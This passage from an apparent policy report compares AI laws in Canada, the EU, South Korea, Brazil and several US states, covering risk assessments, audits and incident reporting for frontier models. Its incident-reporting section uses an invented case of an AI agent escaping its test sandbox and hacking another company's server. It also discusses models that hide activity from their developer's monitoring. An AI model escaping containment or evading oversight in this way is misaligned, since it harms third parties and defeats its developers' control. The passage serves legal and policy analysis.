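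The study also concerns whole legal systems, mostly from the nineteenth century, so its findings can't be used to predict how a single AI statute will fare. But they give a reason not to treat every departure from a foreign text as a loss. A country that assigns a foreign regulator's role to an agency it already has, or rewrites a duty in terms its courts know, may make the duty more effective. However, a bill's sponsor can easily describe weakening a duty as adapting it.

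### Canada's lapsed AI act

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law* lists the Act's main elements as risk assessments, bias mitigation, public reporting, ministerial orders and AI-specific offences.

The act's main duties would have applied to "high-impact" systems. Whoever was responsible for an AI system would have had to assess whether it was high-impact and, if so, identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm and biased output. They would then have had to monitor whether those measures worked and publish a plain description of the system. If its use caused material harm, or was likely to, they would have had to notify the minister as soon as feasible. The minister could have ordered an audit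 if he or she had reasonable grounds to think a company had broken these rules.

The Canadian bill's notification duty was broader in one respect than SB 53's, which mostly covers incidents that have already caused harm. But the bill left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations, so a company reading it in 2022 could not tell whether the duties it set out would apply to them.

The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Its closest federal successor is Bill C-36, which the law firm Miller Thomson describes as the third major attempt to reform Canada's private-sector privacy law, after bills in 2020 and 2022. C-36 was introduced on 15 June 2026 and its next stage is second reading, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026). WeirFoulds reports that C-36 contains no equivalent of the AI act.

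Bill C-36 would bring back one related duty, which came from the privacy half of C-27 rather than its AI act. Organisations would have to give individuals an explanation when they use automated systems for certain predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* notes that both bills require companies to disclose their use of such systems, though C-36 changes the threshold.

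Suppose a bank's software rejects a mortgage application. Under C-36, the applicant could get an explanation if the decision met the bill's threshold. If the software had counted as high-impact under the AI act, someone would also have had to check it for bias and reduce the risk, even if no applicant complained. Colorado made much the same change in 2026, replacing assessments with notices and reviews. Neither necessarily copied the other, because Canada's 2020 bill and Colorado's 2024 act already included a duty to explain decisions.

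Gowling WLG covers C-36 in *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* and a companion note. The companion note gives maximum penalties of $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater, rising to $25 million or 5 percent for certain offences. The same pairs of figures appeared in the AI act, the privacy half of C-27 and the 2020 privacy bill. The figures in C-36 almost certainly come from the privacy bills, so comparing it only with the AI act would suggest the wrong source.

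*Bill C-36* (Government of Canada, 2026) would also create a regulator, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which is the subject of one of the bill's four parts. The commission would also enforce the Safe Social Media Act, a separate bill introduced on 10 June. *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that, in the same two weeks, the government released a new AI strategy and a plan to ban children under 16 from social media. In September, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, promised a regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*, 2026).

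Global News' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work* reports that experts disagreed about concentrating so much power in one body. The more immediate problem for AI oversight is that the commission's powers cover privacy and online safety, and even a strong regulator cannot demand a bias assessment that no statute requires. The commission could still make a future AI law easier to pass, since Parliament would not also have to design an enforcement agency.

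Provincial laws fill part of the gap, but the main ones came before the federal bill lapsed, so they are not successors to it. Since September 2023, Quebec has required businesses to tell people about decisions made entirely by automated means and, on request, to give the reasons. In November 2024, Ontario passed an act that lets the province set rules on public bodies' use of AI, including how they manage risk. The Ontario act does not cover private companies that use AI on their own customers.

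### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive and a revision of the EU's Product Liability Directive on the same day in September 2022. The revision became law in October 2024 and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025.

The two measures had similar tools but covered different claims. Under the AI Liability Directive, a victim would have had to show that somebody was at fault. To help victims, it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault caused the system's harmful output. Under the Product Liability Directive, a victim has to show that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

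| Question | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Revised Product Liability Directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What must the victim show? | Fault and damage, with help in proving causation | A defect, damage and causation, with help in proving the first and last |
| Can a court order disclosure of evidence? | Yes, about high-risk AI systems | Yes, about any product, including software |
| Who can be liable? | Anyone at fault, including an organisation that uses the system | Mainly manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain |
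| Which losses count? | Any that national law recognises | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data |
| Who can claim? | People and organisations | People only |

When an AI product injures someone, the surviving directive does most of what the withdrawn one would have done, and goes further by not requiring the victim to prove fault. If diagnostic software misses a tumour because of a defect, the patient can sue the manufacturer and ask the court to order disclosure of technical evidence.

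The loss is greatest for the harms that high-risk AI laws mainly address. If hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant because of her age, she has suffered no injury and lost no property, so the Product Liability Directive does not help her. It also gives her no claim against an employer who used sound software carelessly. She can still sue under national discrimination or negligence law, but without the disclosure rules and the presumption that the withdrawn directive would have provided.

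The EU adopted the new Product Liability Directive before the Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI Liability Directive, so the first isn't a successor to the second. It probably made the withdrawal easier, because the Commission could say that victims of defective AI already had a remedy.

### Two forms of the Brussels effect

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders without a treaty requiring it. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules to products they sell elsewhere. In the de jure form, other governments write similar rules into their own law.

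Like the California effect, the de facto form depends largely on the cost of keeping two versions of a product. Suppose a separate version for the rest of the world costs a company $d$ a year to maintain, the EU-compliant version costs $k$ more per customer, and the company has $n$ customers outside the EU. Selling only the compliant version is cheaper if

$$d > kn$$

If keeping two versions of a product costs an extra €2 million ($d$) and using one version everywhere costs an extra €10 per customer abroad ($k$), a company with 100,000 customers abroad saves €1 million by using one version. With 300,000, it would save €1 million by keeping two. A requirement that developers must build in early raises $d$, because the company would have to split the product near the start of development and maintain both branches.

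On this reasoning, Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect for medical devices, some worker management systems and some legal technology. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional. They also thought it more likely for risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity than for some other requirements. The AI Act's high-risk rules would cover only an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market, so even a strong effect would not change most products.

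They describe four ways governments might copy the EU. A government may think the EU's rules are a good blueprint, or the EU may promote them in international bodies. A country whose companies already comply with the rules has less to lose by adopting them, and the EU may make access to its market depend on similar rules. These overlap with the ways policies spread between US states. Using the rules as a blueprint could involve learning or emulation, adopting rules that companies already follow resembles competition, and setting conditions on market access is close to coercion.

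Siegmann and Anderljung wrote in August 2022, before the AI Act was final and before ChatGPT, so their conclusions are forecasts. Their view that the United States was unlikely to adopt stricter rules than the EU now looks doubtful. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the draft Great American AI Act would require assessments by independent third parties, whereas the EU generally accepts a manufacturer's own declaration that its system complies. Illinois has already enacted an audit requirement for frontier developers. Siegmann and Anderljung did allow for a "California Effect" on federal AI law, which fits well with the federal draft's use of definitions from the states.

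### When the EU delays the original

The AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing both as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The new start dates would depend on when technical standards and guidance were ready, but would be no later than 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

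The proposal would also have changed some duties. Under the act, a company can decide that its system poses no significant risk even though it falls into a high-risk category, such as hiring. It must then document its reasons and enter the system in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to keep the documentation but drop the database entry, so outsiders could no longer find out which companies had exempted themselves.

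A delay in EU duties affects the two forms of the Brussels effect differently. Companies can respond at once by putting off building the compliant version they might otherwise have sold everywhere. But if another country has already copied the law, its version stays in force until its own legislature changes it. That country may then be enforcing rules that the EU has not yet applied, which is the position Governor Lamont feared for Connecticut and Governor Polis for Colorado.

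South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026, before the original start date for the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Like the EU law, it places extra duties on AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. But it is much milder. It bans no uses of AI outright, requires companies only to make an effort to assess effects on people's rights, and limits fines to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

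The Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korean officials had announced plans for a grace period in September 2025, two months before the Commission published its proposal for a European delay, so they were not responding to the published proposal. They may have known that the Commission was discussing a delay, but complaints from Korean companies are enough to explain the decision.

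Brazil's Senate approved a broad AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. The bill sorts systems by risk, bans some uses and requires impact assessments for high-risk systems, so it resembles the EU's law more closely in structure than South Korea's does. Shortly before the vote, senators removed social media recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list. This was eleven months before the omnibus, so the omnibus did not cause this change either.

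The timing therefore rules out the omnibus as the cause of Brazil's cut and makes it an unlikely cause of Korea's grace period. Both countries softened European-style duties while the EU's own text was still intact, and a government can find such duties expensive without Europe's example. A delay in Brussels could still give opponents elsewhere a new argument, especially in Brazil, where changing a pending bill is easier than amending a law.

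### Resemblance without borrowing

The resemblance between American and European AI laws is a good test case for what counts as borrowing. The GW Regulatory Studies Center finds "striking" similarities between the EU's AI Act and the draft Great American AI Act. Both define which systems they cover and who is responsible for them, require checks that those systems meet safety requirements, and make companies report serious incidents to a public authority.

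Its own explanation does not require copying. It places both texts in the tradition of product-safety law, which regulates goods this way on both sides of the Atlantic. The details of the American draft also match US state laws rather than EU law.

South Korea's law has two more details of uncertain origin. It calls the systems subject to extra duties "high-impact", as Canada's failed act did, but the term is too common to prove borrowing. Its implementing decree sets a threshold for advanced models at 10^26 operations, as US texts do. This is better evidence of borrowing because the EU uses 10^25, but it does not show which US text, if any, the drafters used.

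Public registers of government AI systems share a label, but that label can tell us little about what they record. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 8,368 records from national and international registers covering 72 countries, and checks which of 23 kinds of information each register has fields for.

Every register has fields for a system's name and the organisation responsible for it. Only the US register has a field for how to appeal against a decision, and only the Dutch and US registers cover risks. Argentina's register has five of the 23 fields and the US register has 21. Singapore's is a catalogue of technologies on offer, and nearly half its entries come from one university. A law that requires "a public AI register" could therefore produce anything from a list of names to a register with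 instructions for challenging a decision.

Government agencies also don't always supply the information a register is meant to collect. In the US register, they had filled in an average of only 55 percent of the available fields. Argentina's register was complete, but it had only five fields, which made this easier. The US form is far more demanding, but many entries lack the additional information it requires.

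Das and Guha then looked for signs that registers had influenced one another. For each pair, they divided the number of fields that both registers have by the number that at least one has. If one register has ten fields, another has eight and they share six, the score is 6/12, or 0.5. The average was 0.53. Chile's and Colombia's registers were the most alike, at 0.85, but Mexico's scored 0.83 with a European one.

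If registers spread by copying, those that governments created around the same time might be more alike. Pairs created within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for other pairs. A gap that large would arise by chance about 18 percent of the time, so it does not show convergence.

The test could easily have missed real copying, though. It covers only 16 registers, and it records whether each one has a field for a subject such as human involvement, not how the question is worded. Two governments that used identical wording would score no higher than two that wrote their own questions on the same subjects. Even unrelated registers would also score fairly high, because almost any register would include basic fields such as a system's name. Das and Guha conclude that similar fields "alone cannot establish borrowing", and that governments can copy the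 idea of a register without making it work the same way.

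## What happened to assessment and audit duties

Every frontier AI law and bill from SB 1047 onward deals with risk assessment, but some require far more of developers than others. SB 1047 would have made developers test each model for dangers the bill defined, while SB 53 makes large developers describe how they test.

An assessment rule can contain four separate duties: to assess the risk, act on the result, publish the result, and have an outsider check the assessment. Legislators often kept one of these duties while cutting another, so asking whether "the assessment requirement" as a whole survived would be misleading.

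### What counts as stronger

An assessment duty is stronger if the law, rather than the developer, sets the question the assessment must answer. If an assessment finds a model dangerous, a ban on releasing it is stronger than a duty to explain the release, which is stronger than a duty to describe how the company makes such decisions. A duty to publish full results is stronger than a duty to publish a summary or send the results to an agency in confidence. An outside check is stronger if it starts sooner, happens more often, or covers whether the safety measures are good enough as well as whether the company carried them out.

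These rankings do not account for who has the duty or what the penalties are. In the table, the July 2025 version of SB 53 includes the amendments an Assembly committee proposed that month.

| Text and year | Assess the risk | Act on the result | Publish | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Test for harms defined in the bill; keep records that let others repeat the tests | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Redacted protocol and audit report | Yearly from 2026 |
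| RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | Describe in detail the tests for unreasonable risk | No deployment if the risk is unreasonable | Redacted protocol | Apparently none, though an earlier version had audits |
| SB 53 (July 2025) | Describe the company's tests in specific detail | Explain any release that poses catastrophic risk | Protocol and assessment results, including for internal use | Yearly from 2030 |
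| SB 53 as signed (September 2025) | Describe how the company sets and assesses its own thresholds | Describe how it reviews assessments before deployment | Framework and summaries of results; internal-use summaries stay confidential | None |
| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | As in SB 53, but "in detail" | As in SB 53, but "in detail" | Much as in SB 53 | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus a redacted audit report | Yearly from 2028 |
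| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Publish a framework and risk reports | Licensed verifier judges whether safeguards are acceptable | Framework and risk reports | Reportedly every six months |

### Assessing the risk

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have required developers to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". The bill defined critical harm, so every developer would have had to answer the same question. The assessment would have been due before a developer released a model or used it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance.

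SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law's formal title, requires a framework describing how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for these capabilities. Suppose two companies' models can both guide a novice through most of the steps of making a known pathogen. One company has set its threshold at meaningful help to a novice, and the other at help that lets a novice succeed with no other assistance. Only the first company's model has crossed its threshold, although the models are equally dangerous, and both companies can comply with SB 53.

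SB 1047 would have required that outsiders be able to repeat the tests. The July version of SB 53 required developers only to say how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments, and the final law does not mention reproducibility.

By contrast, the clause on thresholds was added late and survived the September cuts. It turned an existing practice into a duty for the largest developers. *SB 53* (2025), the July analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that companies were already reporting results against thresholds. Google had written that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were close to its high-risk threshold for biological threats.

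SB 53 is arguably stricter than SB 1047 on models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, though it can propose another reasonable schedule. SB 1047 would have required an annual review and an annual statement to the attorney general.

Illinois copied California's wording but delayed some of the duties. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the framework duty, like the audit duty, begins in January 2028, a year after the act takes effect. The duty to publish a report on each new model begins when the act does. During 2027, large developers will therefore have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should matter little, since the same companies need a framework for California.

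### Acting on the result

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for most internal purposes, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, that bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain uses of a model. A New York State Senate text of the bill also required developers to describe in detail how they would test for an unreasonable risk. Developers would still have chosen their own tests for whether a model met the legal standard for deployment.

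California replaced the bar on release with a duty to explain, then dropped that duty. Under the July version of SB 53, a developer that released a model posing a catastrophic risk would have had to publish its reasons, how it reached the decision, and the limits of the assessments it relied on. The final version requires only that a large developer describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. New York then replaced its own bar with California's approach.

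Under SB 53, a company can still commit in its framework not to release a model above a certain threshold. If it breaks that commitment, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company has 30 days after materially changing its framework to publish the change and a justification, so it could drop the commitment, release the model, and publish the change afterwards. The public might still notice, because the company would have to publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time of release. A developer could not have lifted the bar in SB 1047 by rewriting its protocol.

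The bill that senators were negotiating in September 2026 would restore the bar on release in a different form, by letting the federal government block a model it judged unsafe. A company that disagreed would have to go to court. Under SB 1047, the developer would have made the first judgement, and the attorney general would have had to go to court to challenge it. The federal power would be stronger than anything in the state texts, but the senators had not published a bill, so the duty had not really returned yet.

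### Publishing the result

Only the duty to publish clearly became stronger after the veto, at least for the public. SB 1047 would have required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol and a redacted audit report. They would have reported the outcome of a model's risk assessment to the attorney general in the annual compliance statement, but would not have had to publish it. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its assessments and their results whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Illinois requires these summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make companies easier to compare.

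The July version of SB 53 would have required the results themselves instead of summaries, and would have made assessments of internal use public.

In exchange, the attorney general got less access to developers' documents. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general demand the unredacted protocol. SB 53 lets developers redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and its section on frameworks gives the attorney general no such right to see what they removed. Developers must describe and justify their redactions, as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator with a court order could presumably still obtain that text.

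### Audits from California to Illinois

If SB 1047 had become law, developers would have hired their first auditors in 2026. The auditors would have had to follow state regulations and could have faced civil penalties for violations such as recklessly breaking the audit rules.

Audit duties returned to California legislation in July 2025, when the Assembly committee added them to SB 53. The committee compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams, and argued that the state should help create a market for auditors instead of waiting for one to appear. It approved the bill 9 to 0, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The September cuts removed the audit duties before anybody had started preparing for them.

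New York's final RAISE Act does not require independent audits. The committee's July analysis says that it did, but cites an earlier version of the bill than the one the legislature passed. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that the audits advocates had sought did not survive in either California or New York.

Illinois became the first state to require audits of frontier developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. A separate bill in the same General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, had already proposed audits. It would have required a public risk assessment every 90 days and a yearly audit of whether the developer had followed its own protocol.

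Objections in Illinois changed the audit clause but did not remove it. The Daily Herald reports that Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state emergency agency and an advocacy group raised concerns about SB 315. Legislators responded by clarifying who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect confidential information, and they moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. According to LegiScan, the first Senate amendment was filed on 11 May 2026 and the bill cleared the legislature on 29 May.

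Virginia dropped the audit as a duty on companies and kept only a study of whether audits would work. SB 384 directs state officials to evaluate the feasibility and impact of a system of "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would check AI developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). The provision requires nothing of developers, though a good study could give legislators better evidence than a veto does.

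The federal draft uses the same kind of organisation and would require large developers to hire verifiers licensed by a federal centre. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that audits would be every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A model released just after one audit might be in use for almost six months before the next, compared with almost a year under a yearly schedule. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced one part of the draft as a bill, which still requires independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

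### What an Illinois auditor has to check

SB 1047 and SB 315 both require an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this section". A text comparison would count this as an exact match, but the two sections contain different requirements.

The section of SB 1047 that auditors would have checked included the duty to take reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. An auditor could hardly have judged compliance with it without asking whether the safeguards were good enough. The corresponding section of Illinois's SB 315 requires a large developer to publish a framework on ten topics, follow it, review it every year, report on new models and avoid misleading statements. An auditor can check all of this without deciding whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe.

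In the audit report, the auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor is not required to judge whether the tests or safeguards are adequate.

Suppose a company commits in its framework to give each model a 20-question biology test and deploy any model that scores below 90 percent. A model scores 85 percent and the company deploys it. An Illinois auditor could report full compliance even if the test was too easy to detect a dangerous model, or too short to give a reliable result. Under SB 1047, the auditor would have had to ask whether a company taking reasonable care would rely on that test.

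An Illinois audit could still address whether a company's safeguards are adequate. If a company claims that its safeguards work and the auditor finds that they obviously don't, the claim may be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which the same section prohibits. The company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so audits may come to cover the quality of safeguards if the profession starts to treat that as part of the job.

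The act also describes its audits inconsistently. Its clause on equivalent federal rules refers to audits that match those in Illinois and cover a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". But the duty to report incidents is outside the section that auditors must check. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as covering a model's risks and the measures against them, which goes further than the audit clause. A court or the attorney general could favour this broader reading, though the narrower one fits the clause better.

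The federal draft would have verifiers judge whether frameworks are adequate. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says that they would assess whether frameworks "achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines this phrase, according to the office's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Cybersecurity Dive describes the verifiers' task more narrowly, as auditing compliance with the transparency requirements. The sponsors' account deserves more weight, though the draft may require both kinds of review.

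Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from disclosure to verification. This is right as long as verification means checking that companies keep their promises. Such checks are an improvement over California, where outsiders have little means of knowing whether a company followed its framework. However, a company can pass the audit more easily with a weak framework than with an ambitious one, which adds to the incentive to promise little. The July version of SB 53 would have partly remedied this by having auditors also check whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the company's safety practices.

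The Illinois act has some rules to keep auditors independent. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but can forbid note-taking and require the work to take place on its premises. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who needs no licence. Unlike SB 1047, the act assigns no agency to write audit standards. Its penalties apply to developers, not auditors.

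Under SB 315, the state will see less information than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. Both offices can request access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full report on request. But SB 315 also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so its drafters may have expected the state to obtain some.

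There may not be enough auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the statute describes does not exist. Illinois allowed about 18 months between the signing of the act and the start of the audit duty, while California's deleted clause would have allowed more than four years. The framework duty starts on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor hired early in 2028 would have only a short record of compliance with Illinois law to examine.

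### Why impact assessments fared worse

Colorado's 2026 replacement act dropped the impact assessments that the 2024 act would have required of deployers, and did not replace them with even a weaker version. Many state privacy laws still require impact assessments.

Colorado's assessments were more demanding than those in the frontier laws in one respect. The act told deployers to look for discrimination against protected groups, while SB 53 lets a developer decide which level of danger counts. Colorado's assessments were also weaker in one respect, because no outsider had to check them. Colorado's duty disappeared, while the duty that lets companies set their own threshold spread to two more states.

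The number of firms covered is an obvious explanation, but it could work in either direction. A few rich companies can organise against a law more easily than thousands of small ones, and the frontier developers did much to stop SB 1047. Colorado's deployers were harder to organise, but they included employers, landlords and schools in every legislator's district. A sponsor could also negotiate with nearly all the frontier developers because there were so few, but not with every Colorado business that might buy hiring software.

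The total cost of each duty probably mattered more than the cost per company. Suppose, using invented figures, that a frontier audit costs $2 million and an impact assessment costs $30,000. The audit would cost 0.4 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and much less for the largest ones. The assessment would cost a similar share, 0.5 percent, for a deployer with 60 employees and revenue of $6 million. But five frontier developers would spend $10 million in total, while 5,000 such deployers would spend $150 million, or more if some had several systems to assess. Colorado's duty could therefore produce far more complaints even if neither duty was especially expensive for a single firm.

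Existing practice favoured the frontier duties. The major developers already published frameworks, so a law requiring frameworks mainly affected companies that might stop or had never started. Many of Colorado's deployers, by contrast, would probably have been doing an impact assessment for the first time. Existing practice also helps explain why California kept the requirement that companies describe their own thresholds, which they already did, but dropped the provision letting the state decide whether they could release a model, which they did not.

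The two laws also had different political associations. Frontier laws concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and Republicans can support them without taking a position on discrimination. The Republican leaders of both Illinois chambers, John Curran and Tony McCombie, were among SB 315's sponsors. Colorado's act became part of a national argument about diversity policy, and the Justice Department attacked it on those grounds. Framing a bill around catastrophic risks gives it only limited protection, though, since the White House also opposed Utah's frontier bill.

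These four explanations are hard to separate because they all favour the frontier laws. They also cannot explain why California's legislature deleted audits in September 2025 and Illinois's legislature passed them eight months later. Both states faced the same few companies, similar costs and the same catastrophic risks, and independent audits were not established practice in either year. But by May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, whereas OpenAI had only refrained from publicly opposing SB 53. By then, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had also made the danger easier to see. Illinois also had a governor willing to sign a stricter law than California's. The audit duty probably depended more on these circumstances than on anything that distinguishes frontier assessments from Colorado's.

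## What happened to incident-reporting duties

Unlike audits and bans on unsafe releases, incident reporting is in every frontier AI text from SB 1047 to the draft Great American AI Act. Legislators changed the definition of an incident far more than the reporting deadline, which applies only to events that meet the definition. Comparisons of these texts still often concentrate on deadlines. For example, the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's 72-hour limit a "marked departure" from California's 15 days.

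An invented case makes the texts easier to compare. During a test of its hacking skills, an AI agent escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's server. On day 2, the developer's engineers find logs that suggest a break-in, and on day 10 they confirm it. Both the model and the developer are large enough for every text to cover them. In the first version, nobody gets hurt. In the second, the server belongs to a clinic, the break-in injures a patient by interrupting their treatment, and the evidence from day 2 also suggests the injury.

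### What counts as an incident

SB 1047 covered any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways, even if no one was injured. Two of the four fit the escape: a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user", and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

New York's original RAISE Act had a similar list, but its test was slightly broader than SB 1047's. An incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Suppose the developer shuts the escaped agent down within an hour and fixes the fault that let it out. Under SB 1047, the developer could argue that the escape did not increase the risk, because the risk is now lower than before. Under New York's wording, the escape would still be evidence that the controls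 were weaker than people had thought.

Gluck says that New York's qualifiers raised the bar for reporting. The bar is higher than under a bare list of events, but much lower than under a law that requires an injury. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in September 2025 by limiting certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Theft of model weights and loss of control now count only if they cause death or bodily injury.

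SB 53 also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, but property damage counts only if it exceeds $1 billion. If the agent destroyed $900 million of another company's data without injuring anyone, the developer would probably not have to report it.

The remaining category, deception, requires no injury. It would cover the escape if the agent had hidden its activity from the developer's monitoring in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The category excludes deception during evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". That exception probably wouldn't apply here, because the test was designed to measure hacking skills, not whether the model would deceive its developer. It probably would apply if the developer had designed the test to see whether the agent would evade monitoring, even though the agent then reached a real company's server.

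The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 have the same four categories. New York's new definition therefore mostly excludes harmless escapes, which its old one covered.

The federal draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), reverses California's cut. It repeats the first fifteen words of California's category on model weights but omits the last seven, which require death or bodily injury. It also counts as incidents any loss of control of a model and any failure of its "risk-mitigation measures". It has no separate category for deception, but if a model evaded its developer's monitoring, that might count as a failure of those measures.

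### When the clock starts

The deadlines differ in both length and starting point. SB 53 and the federal draft give a developer 15 days from discovering the incident. In the invented case, the report would be due on day 25 if discovery means confirming what happened, or on day 17 if it means finding the first evidence.

Under SB 1047 and both versions of the RAISE Act, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it or having facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. A vague suspicion would not be enough, but logs of an AI agent connecting to a stranger's server might be. If they are, the report is due on day 5.

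New York's final wording has a possible loophole. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires a developer to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred "or" within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has. A developer could argue that it may choose between these deadlines and wait until it has confirmed the incident. A court would probably reject this argument because it would leave the reasonable-belief deadline with no effect. Illinois avoids the problem by using only the reasonable-belief test.

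That test lowers how certain a developer must be before it has to report, but it doesn't lower the amount of harm required. Under the current New York and Illinois laws, a developer that reasonably believes its agent has escaped does not have to report the escape unless it also reasonably believes that somebody has been hurt or that another category applies.

### The same escape under six texts

The table is based on three assumptions: the logs from day 2 support a reasonable belief, discovery means confirmation on day 10, and the agent did not deceive its developer.

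| Text | Nobody hurt | One person injured | Who receives the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Due on day 5 if the escape increased the risk of critical harm | Same as with no injury | Attorney general |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Due on day 5 if the escape is evidence of increased risk | Same as with no injury | Attorney general and the homeland security division |
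| SB 53 | No report | Due on day 25 | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act as amended | No report | Due on day 5 | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 | No report | Due on day 5 | State emergency agency and attorney general |
| Federal draft | Due on day 25 | Due on day 25 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

The federal draft requires a report even when nobody is hurt, which New York does not, although New York's reporting deadline is shorter. Cutting the deadline in SB 53 from 15 days to one hour would still not require anyone to tell the state about an escape that caused no harm.

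Governor Hochul proposed California's 15-day deadline and reports only on incidents that had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In negotiations, New York's legislators instead got the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test, so the escape that injures a patient must be reported 20 days earlier than in California. But they accepted California's definition of an incident, so New York does not require a report of the harmless escape. Their June bill would probably have required one by day 5.

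The difference in strictness could also cause trouble if Congress passed the federal reporting rules without displacing the state laws. New York's office may let developers comply through a federal rule that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own. The federal draft defines incidents more broadly but gives developers five times as long to report them, so the office would have to decide which difference matters more. If it accepted the federal rule, developers would have to send it copies of their federal reports when they filed them.

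### The 24-hour rule

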